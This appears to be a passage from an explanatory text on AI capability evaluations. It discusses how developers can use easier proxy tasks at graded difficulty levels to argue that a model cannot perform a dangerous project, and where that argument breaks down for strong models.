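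Developers can build deliberately easier proxies without secret information. In the invented example, the developer could test whether the model can diagnose a simple failure in a school experiment or plan a week of routine laboratory work. If it cannot, it is unlikely to manage the harder versions. This approach is attractive because the developer does not need precise weights and only has to show that the dangerous task requires everything the easy task does.

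One failure on an easy task would not be enough to predict failure on harder ones, because language models have uneven abilities. Zhou and colleagues note that a model may solve very hard mathematics problems and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. But across many questions, they found that success generally falls as they become more demanding. A developer should therefore use many easy tasks at several levels of difficulty and check that the model's results get worse as the tasks get harder. An irregular pattern would be a reason to doubt that failure on the easy tasks predicts failure on the hard ones.

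Proxy tasks that are easier than the dangerous project are most useful for weak models. A strong model will pass them, and the developer then learns only that they can't use failure on these tasks to argue that the model is incapable of the project. Making the tasks harder until the model fails wouldn't support that argument either, because the tasks might then be harder than the project.
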